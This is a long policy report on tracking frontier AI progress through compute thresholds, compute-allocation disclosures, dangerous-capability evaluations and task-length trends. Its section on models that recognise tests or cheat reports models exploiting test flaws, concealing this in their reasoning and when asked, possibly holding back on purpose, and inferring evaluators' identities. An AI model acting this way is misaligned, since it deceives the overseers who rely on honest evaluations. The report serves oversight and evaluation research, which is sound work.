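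At fivefold growth a year, frontier training runs take about 17 months to grow from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to California's threshold of 10^26. The largest clusters can now far exceed both. If SpaceXAI devoted all of Colossus 2 to one run at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about six hours and 10^26 in under three days. A government notified only when a run crosses a threshold would learn almost nothing about the run's final size, so declarations should state the planned total.

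Sources disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall because they want thresholds to serve different purposes. Belfield expects them to rise so that they continue to cover only a few frontier models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous training, and says fixed thresholds become outdated because developers need less compute each year for the same capability. On that view, thresholds should fall. At the current growth rate, a threshold of 10^26 meant to pick out the largest models would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. One meant to catch every model with the capabilities that today take 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 over the same period, even on a low estimate of algorithmic progress.

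A government could keep a low compute threshold for requiring a short notice and a high, regularly updated one for choosing which models to test thoroughly, since a single threshold cannot serve both purposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability evaluations to recalibrate a threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The EU's rules allow for this, since the Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law.

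### The falling compute cost of a capability

The faster algorithmic efficiency (the capability developers get from a given amount of compute) improves, the sooner a compute threshold becomes outdated. One common estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, another puts it at about sixfold, and some calculations give 16- to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Low estimates tend to isolate improvements in the training method, while the highest compare a new model with an older one of equal ability and count every reason the new one took less compute, including what it learned from other models.

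If the required compute falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes ln(10)/ln(g) years. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16x | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

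On the low estimate, a capability that now requires more training compute than California's threshold would require less than the EU's lower threshold in about two years. On the highest estimate, this would happen within seven months, and a developer could soon achieve the capability with a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

Efficiency gains also lower the alert level. Suppose a government judged that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP using today's methods would be dangerous, and needed a year to learn of such a run and respond. With compute growing fivefold a year, the government would have to act at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency also triples each year, the frontier advances as if compute had grown fifteenfold, so the government would have to act at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the compute already used to train Grok 4.

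Training compute also leaves out much of what now makes models capable. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computation goes into running the model to produce attempts, which from outside looks much like serving customers. An estimate based only on the initial training on text would miss this computation.

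A model can also do better if it spends more computation on each problem during use. A training compute threshold doesn't count this computation, even though a model that is harmless when it uses little can be dangerous when it uses a lot. Counting chips also understates how fast capacity for such use is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

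Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes training compute a less reliable indicator. The second model's developer benefits from the compute that went into the first, but that compute is not counted in the second model's total. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) reports that smaller and cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year.

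Whether this makes large training runs less important depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that keeps increasing its training budget with one whose budget stays constant, where both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the difference between the two eventually shrinks towards zero on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. On many measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the developer with the growing budget stays ahead. If the danger is that a model can explain one particular harmful procedure correctly, many developers will eventually develop such a model, and a government will no longer be able to use compute to decide which of them to watch. The largest runs remain the ones to watch when the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, for instance in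 finding software flaws before defenders do.

### How companies divide their compute

A company's total compute is a weak guide to how fast its models will improve, because much of it may serve customers. *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (Tangermann) describes a memo according to which OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4 GW. These totals do not show which company used more compute for research. Answering that also requires each company's compute allocation, the shares that go to research, training and customers. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold in a year and its research share rose from 40% to 65%, its research compute would grow about fourfold, but an outsider counting its chips would see only the 2.5-fold increase.

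Companies deliberately divide their compute between projects, but governments have no regular access to the figures. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the researcher Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI shortly after telling a team that Google had cut their compute in favour of another project.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that frontier companies regularly report how they use their compute, and that independent auditors check the reports. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that made the proposal in November 2026, wants to slow frontier AI development. It regards the disclosures as the first step because a limit on research compute is of little use if nobody can measure that compute. The measurements would be just as useful to a government that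 did not intend to impose a limit.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, who started it and, for research, the code and data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, since it may use several kinds of chip, and sorts the jobs by purpose. Capabilities research means anything that helps produce more capable models.
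3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of a random sample of the projects it counted as something else.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In Dean and Larsen's invented example, capabilities research takes about two-thirds of the compute and serving customers takes about a fifth. The rest goes to safety filters and other research or sits idle. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to misreport, but this figure does not come from a trial. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

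Classifying how companies use compute is probably the hardest problem. A safety experiment may also teach researchers how to build a better model, and a company may use the same internal coding assistant for both a product and a training run. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) concludes that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignore jobs that use very little compute. The simplest alternative is to count everything an AI company does, which would avoid disputes over classification but would not show how the company allocates its compute.

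The difficulty of defining research compute is less serious for monitoring than for a cap. Under a cap, companies would argue over every borderline project and have reason to describe research as something else. A government tracking only the trend can tolerate a somewhat too broad definition, as long as it doesn't change. If the measured research share rises from 40% to 65% under the same rules, research has taken up a larger share of compute, even if the true figures are 35% and 60%.

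The risk of revealing secrets is a more serious objection to frequent publication. An article in War on the Rocks about a possible agreement between the United States and China warns that even a series of aggregate reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to someone with satellite images and hiring data. It argues that monitors need to check a fact without exposing the secrets around it, but considers this unproven against a determined state. The problem is easier to solve for domestic monitoring. Lifland regards public disclosure as desirable but not essential, so companies could report confidentially to the government every two weeks and publish rounded figures much later. This would also reduce the commercial harm, though officials would have to protect a collection of secrets that would be a very attractive target.

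The cost depends mostly on how much detail the auditor needs. Companies presumably record much of their chip usage already, because compute is scarce and they have to divide it among teams. Consistent labels across several types of chip would be a new expense, as would auditors who understand the research well enough to challenge those labels. A government could begin with quarterly totals in four or five categories from the few largest developers and ask for project descriptions only where a share changes sharply. That would cost less than the full proposal and give weaker assurance, but it would be much better than the guesswork the government has to rely on now.

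### Who could build a frontier model, and when

Of the compute indicators, data centre construction gives the longest warning of large training runs. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at between just over one year and about 3.6 years. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. A 90-day training run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would take about 10^28 FLOP, more than 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A government can therefore already identify Meta and a handful of other companies that will probably be able to do a training run of this size in 2028.

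Dates are the least certain part of the data on new data centres. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Hindustan Times that companies cancel announced projects or build them significantly smaller. Tangermann cites reports that about half of the US data centres due to open faced delay or cancellation. Even the dates of milestones identified from satellite images need care, because Epoch AI gives the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached each one. An agency should give little weight to announcements and more to visible construction, such as roofs and cooling equipment. It should also expect large sites to open late more often than early.

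A government also has to find out who will use each site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 but Anthropic as its user. In June, it listed no user for a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that could rival Hyperion. Rental agreements are often secret, so the government has to get this information from the cloud providers or the developers.

A government cannot tell from any of this what the resulting model will be able to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A complete record of OpenAI's chips could have shown beforehand that the company could train a larger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that GPT-6 Astra would be able to break into AISI's Zero Energy network.

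## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

AISI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do to Zero Energy by letting the model attack it. A test like this cannot start until the model exists, but evaluators can get some earlier warning by testing for the abilities that a dangerous capability requires.

### How evaluators build a test

Evaluators start with a way harm could occur, such as a criminal using an AI agent to take over a company's computers. They list the steps this would require and design harmless tasks that stand in for them. For cyberattacks, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

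Evaluators next try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They give the model tools, a budget of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), and software that lets it act over many steps. They often switch off the developer's safeguards too, because a determined attacker might get around them. For the same reason, AISI gave models internet access in some tests, including the one in which agents acted against real people.

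A score also needs a human baseline. AISI estimates that a person would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Timing experts gives a more reliable figure, and AISI has done this for over a third of its shorter cyber tasks.

The last element is a statement of uncertainty, which is often large because evaluators run long tests only a few times. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a success rate of 10%, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success.

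### Testing for precursor abilities

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wants evaluators to look for the smaller abilities a model would need to cause a given harm. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) arranges these abilities in zones, from basic skills to those closest to catastrophe. Under this proposal, developers would tell government testing bodies as soon as they found one of these abilities in a model, before releasing the model, and the testing bodies would alert each other.

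Precursors give earlier warning largely because of arithmetic. Suppose an attack takes five steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are equally hard and independent, the chance of completing the attack is the chance of completing one step, multiplied by itself five times:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
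| 95% | 77% |

A model that succeeds at each step of an attack half the time would most likely fail all of ten attempts at the whole attack. Evaluators who tested only the whole attack would record a zero and miss the 50% success rate that testing each step would show.

On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyberattack test, the average number of steps completed gave earlier notice of progress than the number of completed attacks. No model finished the test before Mythos Preview, so a count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero until April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an increase in the success rate on each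 step from about 96% to 98% would be enough to double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts per version, the difference could also be due to chance.

Some steps are harder than others, and a model that gets stuck on an early step can't show whether it could complete later ones. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the office part of the network. AISI therefore learned little about whether the model could attack the industrial part. Starting some runs at later steps would help test this.

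Company safety frameworks set thresholds for precursors. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, begins with cheap benchmarks whose cut-offs are well below the scores of human experts. If a model exceeds any cut-off, the company has to start thorough testing. Evaluators then look for tasks that any dangerous model could do but this model cannot, even after a serious effort to elicit the capability.

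METR's template requires thorough tests for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute quadruples in about six months, so the two rules give nearly the same schedule. That schedule may be too slow for cyber capabilities. If these double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they grow 2.4-fold between tests, and the alert level would have to be no higher than about 40% of the danger level to allow for that growth.

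Failing a precursor test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that cannot do a necessary step cannot do the whole task. A model that passes may still lack other necessary abilities, so precursor tests produce more false alarms than tests of the final ability. The list of precursors may also be incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so their thresholds cover only known dangers.

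### Cyberattack, the best-measured case

Cyber tests are relatively easy to build because evaluators can simulate the target, run the test many times and see at once whether the model succeeded. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Models completed under 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

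AISI tracks the trend in these results by estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

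The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Measurements are much less reliable at the upper end of the scale, because only six tasks take experts eight hours or more and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can show that such a model is above the old trend but can no longer measure how far above.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI built Zero Energy as a harder test, with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The two Astra models' perfect records are based on 12 completed runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, with a median of 15.4 hours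 and $168 per run, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An agency that recorded only success rates would have missed this improvement.

The test was in some ways easier than attacking a real company. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, one Windows protection was off, and no security team was watching the network. But AISI regards the result as a lower bound, because bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human partner could improve it.

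*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The apparent conflict with the Zero Energy result may arise because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and AISI's network had no defenders. In Irregular's evasion test, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. A government should therefore track evasion separately, because spending on detection is still worthwhile if models become better at breaking in but not at staying unnoticed.

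OpenAI also classifies its own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal

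In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High, the level below Critical, for the first time, as a precaution. In August it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was Critical. On 3 September it unveiled GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi.

The move from High to Critical took about seven months, but OpenAI's announcements gave outsiders only about four weeks' notice. A scale with so few levels cannot show when a model is approaching the next level. A government should ask for the test results behind each classification, especially since the company classifies its own models and has to interpret words like "many" and "hardened".

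### Biology and persuasion

Evaluators cannot test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by letting them try to make one. METR's template describes the usual substitute, in which non-experts attempt safe laboratory tasks that require similar skills, and only some of them can use the model. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift.

The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of participants with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate per task about 1.4-fold, but the uncertainty interval included the possibility of no effect.

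The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a completion rate 9 percentage points lower with AI to one 6 points higher, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 640 people, four times as many as this one had.

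Such trials are also slow. Researchers have to recruit novices, train them in laboratory safety and supervise weeks of practical work, and more computing power would not speed this up. By the time they publish, developers have usually released stronger models. There appears to be no comparable result for the models of 2026.

Written tests are much faster. METR's template cites a test about laboratory protocols on which human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73% and its older GPT-4o 57%. By December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology was reporting that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The randomised trial gives little support to the second claim, though results may differ with other tasks and participants.

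Written tests measure a precursor, because carrying out a protocol requires knowing it. While models scored well below experts, a government could conclude that they were unlikely to help a novice much. Models no longer score that low, but a high score does not show that a novice using one could succeed in a laboratory. In biology, models have therefore passed the alert level, but nobody knows how far they are from the danger level. This is a case for low-cost precautions and for a standing trial programme, with participants and a laboratory ready before the next model is released. Some other precursors can be tested without a laboratory. For example, AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information.

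Testing persuasion also requires human participants, but the experiments are quicker because an attempt to persuade someone takes minutes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debate champions and professional canvassers are an unusually strong human baseline, and an agency could repeat the experiment with each new model. Deciding what result should count as dangerous is difficult. AI has already passed the obvious threshold of outperforming experts, and it is hard to say how much more persuasive it would have to become to change an election or make fraud much more common.

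### Weak elicitation

An evaluation with poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. The token budget is especially important. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A small budget also hides the speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models of the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. The table shows what this does to the alert level if reporting takes two months and a response takes ten:

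| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Alert level, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 35% |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 17% |
| 2.9 months | February estimate with a 60% steeper trend | 6% |

Because a model's score can depend on its token budget, evaluators should test at several budgets and publish the score at each. METR (2026) suggests that a single score is good enough if a larger budget barely changes it, but that the measure has to take the budget into account if the score is still rising. AISI found that scores on cyber tasks kept rising with the budget, while on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

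Larger budgets are affordable for most tests so far. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a dozen runs of Zero Energy cost about $2,000, which is small compared with the five months of work needed to build the range. Longer tasks could change this. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

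### Models that recognise a test or cheat

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had, despite precautions, identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed part of a timeline of AISI's research.

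Evaluators can remove clues that a model is being tested, then put them back and check whether its scores change. They can also train the model to attempt the task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. METR's template recommends this training as part of elicitation. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access to models' internal workings, since outward behaviour alone may mislead them. Developers rarely have to grant such access. A low score deserves less confidence when evaluators could study the model only from outside.

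Models can inflate their scores by cheating, which means exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules instead of solving the task. AISI found that every model it checked had tried this. The models often didn't mention it in their written reasoning and didn't reliably disclose it when asked. The Decoder reports that the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of successful runs before counting those runs, and when there are hundreds, use software to find the suspicious ones.

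### Late and selective results

Many results arrive too late to give much warning. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it mid-month, and the public learned the result on 1 December, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September, but the Zero Energy test was apparently not in use until later. A model that could solve the test was therefore already available, though with safeguards, before AISI could measure this ability.

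Testing internal models at fixed intervals during training would give earlier results. METR's template also requires a company to argue, before it scales up a model, that the next version will not cross a dangerous threshold without the right protections. An outside party must approve the argument. This would give a government a forecast to check against the eventual result. Testing also has to continue after release, because a model can become more capable without getting a new name, as happened between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

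A developer can also run a test several ways and publish the most convenient result. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%, and its developer runs five sets of ten attempts. The odds are better than even that at least one set contains one success or none. If the developer publishes only that set, readers will think the model is much weaker than it is, even though every published number is accurate.

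To prevent selective reporting, developers should register each test with the monitoring body before running it and report every result, including those from abandoned runs. Medical regulators have researchers register trials for the same reason. The full results can stay confidential where publishing them would help an attacker. Governments should also apply this rule to their own tests, since the American testing centre can no longer publish its model assessments.

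### From a score to a level of risk

A model's score of 73% on expert tasks does not measure how likely a serious attack is, and company frameworks offer little help in judging this. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies first state the probability and severity of harm they will tolerate, then pair each capability threshold with a required level of protection and explain why this protection keeps the risk below the limit.

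Such an assessment covers how well safeguards work, as well as what a model can do with them off. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, eight of them would still give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, which makes repeated attempts harder. These protections would not apply to an open-weight model with the same ability, which the NCSC expects to exist during 2027.

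The NCSC's response to Zero Energy is a reasonable example of how to turn a score into a judgement about risk. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, combined AISI's result with what the NCSC knows about the security of British organisations. According to Help Net Security, he concluded that the newest models could possibly, and perhaps likely, break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. He gave no percentage, and the evidence would hardly have supported one, but officials can act on his judgement and the NCSC can revise it when the models or the networks change.

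### What to record each time

Government evaluators have recorded the conditions of their tests for some time. A joint American and British report on OpenAI's o1 (NIST, 2024) had sections on how the evaluators set up the agent, how many attempts it made, what the attempts cost and how uncertain the results were. A monitoring body should record these items for every test, because scores cannot be compared without them. The table lists them for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

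| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Pre-release version, 10–13 November 2026 |
| Access | Early access from the developer; internet off |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Budget used | Median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 per run |
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt; NCSC reviewers had found no complete route to the target |
| Result and 95% interval | 12 of 12 runs; 74% to 100% |
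| Known faults | Too much internal access at the start; no human defenders |

The baseline is the weakest entry because nobody knows how long a skilled human team would have needed. The NCSC reviewed the design for the network's builders but did not spend days attacking the network.

An agency also has to decide which test conditions to keep constant. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for its trend so that it can compare old and new models, although it knows the limit understates what they can do. An agency should run each important model twice, once under the old conditions for the trend and once with the best available elicitation for the alert level. Whenever it changes its tools or tasks, it should also retest at least one older model, so that it can tell whether a higher score comes from the change or from a more dangerous model.

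## Trends in the length of task AI can complete

AISI's cyber trend uses a measure called the time horizon, which METR developed for software work in general. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A horizon in hours has no maximum, so in principle it can keep rising after models have solved every question on an ordinary test. It is also easy for a minister to understand, since 160 hours is about a month of full-time work. But METR can only measure horizons up to about the length of its longest tasks, and the best models of 2026 have passed that limit.

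### How METR measures a time horizon

METR goes through five steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. The blog emptysqua.re gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in four and nine hours, the task counts as a six-hour task.
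3. It gives a model tools and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.
5. It plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

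The curve in the fourth step has a simple form. If a task takes a person time t and the model's 50% horizon is H, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

The exponent b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, almost 11 times shorter. This implies b is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would take over a year to reach 4 hours 49 minutes.

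The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 30% chance on a 20-hour task, four times its 50% horizon. Repeated attempts help less than such percentages suggest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks about as long as its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI system can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

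### How fast time horizons are growing

In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170-task suite with a 228-task suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The table compares 50% horizons, in minutes, on the two suites, with METR's uncertainty intervals in brackets.

| Model and release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
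| o3, April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error, and the correction lowered its task-length estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

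People quote several doubling times for this series, mostly because they start the trend in different years:

- **About 7 months** is the trend from 2019 to 2025 on the original suite. METR's January figure for it is 196 days, closer to six and a half months. The newer suite gives the same result, but only with the old estimates for models before 2023.
- **131 days** is the trend since 2023 on Time Horizon 1.1, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. The original suite gave 165 days for the same period.
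- **89 days** is the trend since 2024 on Time Horizon 1.1. The original suite gave 109 days.
- **About 4 months** is a rounded figure from several later analyses. In May 2026, for example, AISI calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

Part of the difference between the suites comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon by about a third and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, but it still considers the new suite better.

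The starting year matters more. On Time Horizon 1.1, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 131 to 89 days, but leaves fewer models to estimate it from. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. The reasoning is presumably that developers can expand a small part of their budget very quickly, but a large part can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

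That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

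METR's data cannot show when growth in task length will end. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. But an S-curve also looks exponential in its early part, so small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

### An alert level for month-long tasks

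Suppose a government decides that AI would be dangerous once it could complete tasks of 160 hours half the time. It needs 12 months in total to receive a measurement and complete its response. The formula for alert levels then gives the following values:

| Doubling time | Alert level |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 hours |
| 131 days | 23 hours |
| 4 months | 20 hours |
| 3.6 months | 16 hours |
| 89 days | 9 hours |

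METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, so a government using that suite could not reliably tell when AI reached an alert level of 20, 23 or 49 hours. It could measure a 9-hour horizon, but an alert at that level would come too early if progress were slower than assumed. With a doubling time of seven months, AI would take almost two and a half years to get from 9 to 160 hours, and the government would have acted about 17 months too early.

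By this reckoning, most of the alerts should already have gone off. Opus 4.6 passed 9 hours in February 2026. If The Information's figure of a 40-hour working week is right, models have since passed every level in the table except 49 hours. Going from 40 hours to 160 would take two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate. A government that began a 12-month response in November 2026 would finish about five months after models reached 160 hours.

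Uncertainty in the estimates makes the choice harder. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's estimate for the best public models in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 61 hours. The true value could have been below every alert level in the table or above all of them. A government could start inexpensive responses when the upper end of the interval crosses the alert level, and expensive ones when the central estimate does.

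METR's public estimates can also lag behind model releases. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation and check the results, and it doesn't test every notable model. It added no models to its public chart between 8 May and at least mid-August 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among those missing. A government relying on the chart would have had to assume that horizons had nearly doubled over that period.

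### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on 5 of them and estimated the length of the other 26. Errors in those estimates affect the results for the strongest models most, because the longest tasks are the ones that still distinguish between them. The larger task suite did reduce uncertainty, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

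Paying people to complete the tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. Having three people complete each of 20 tasks that take 160 hours would require 9,600 hours of skilled labour. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost almost $1 million, and more if some people failed. This is about a tenth of the American testing centre's yearly budget, so it would be a serious expense there but affordable for AISI. Since the work would take at least a month, an agency should commission the tasks well before they are needed to test a model.

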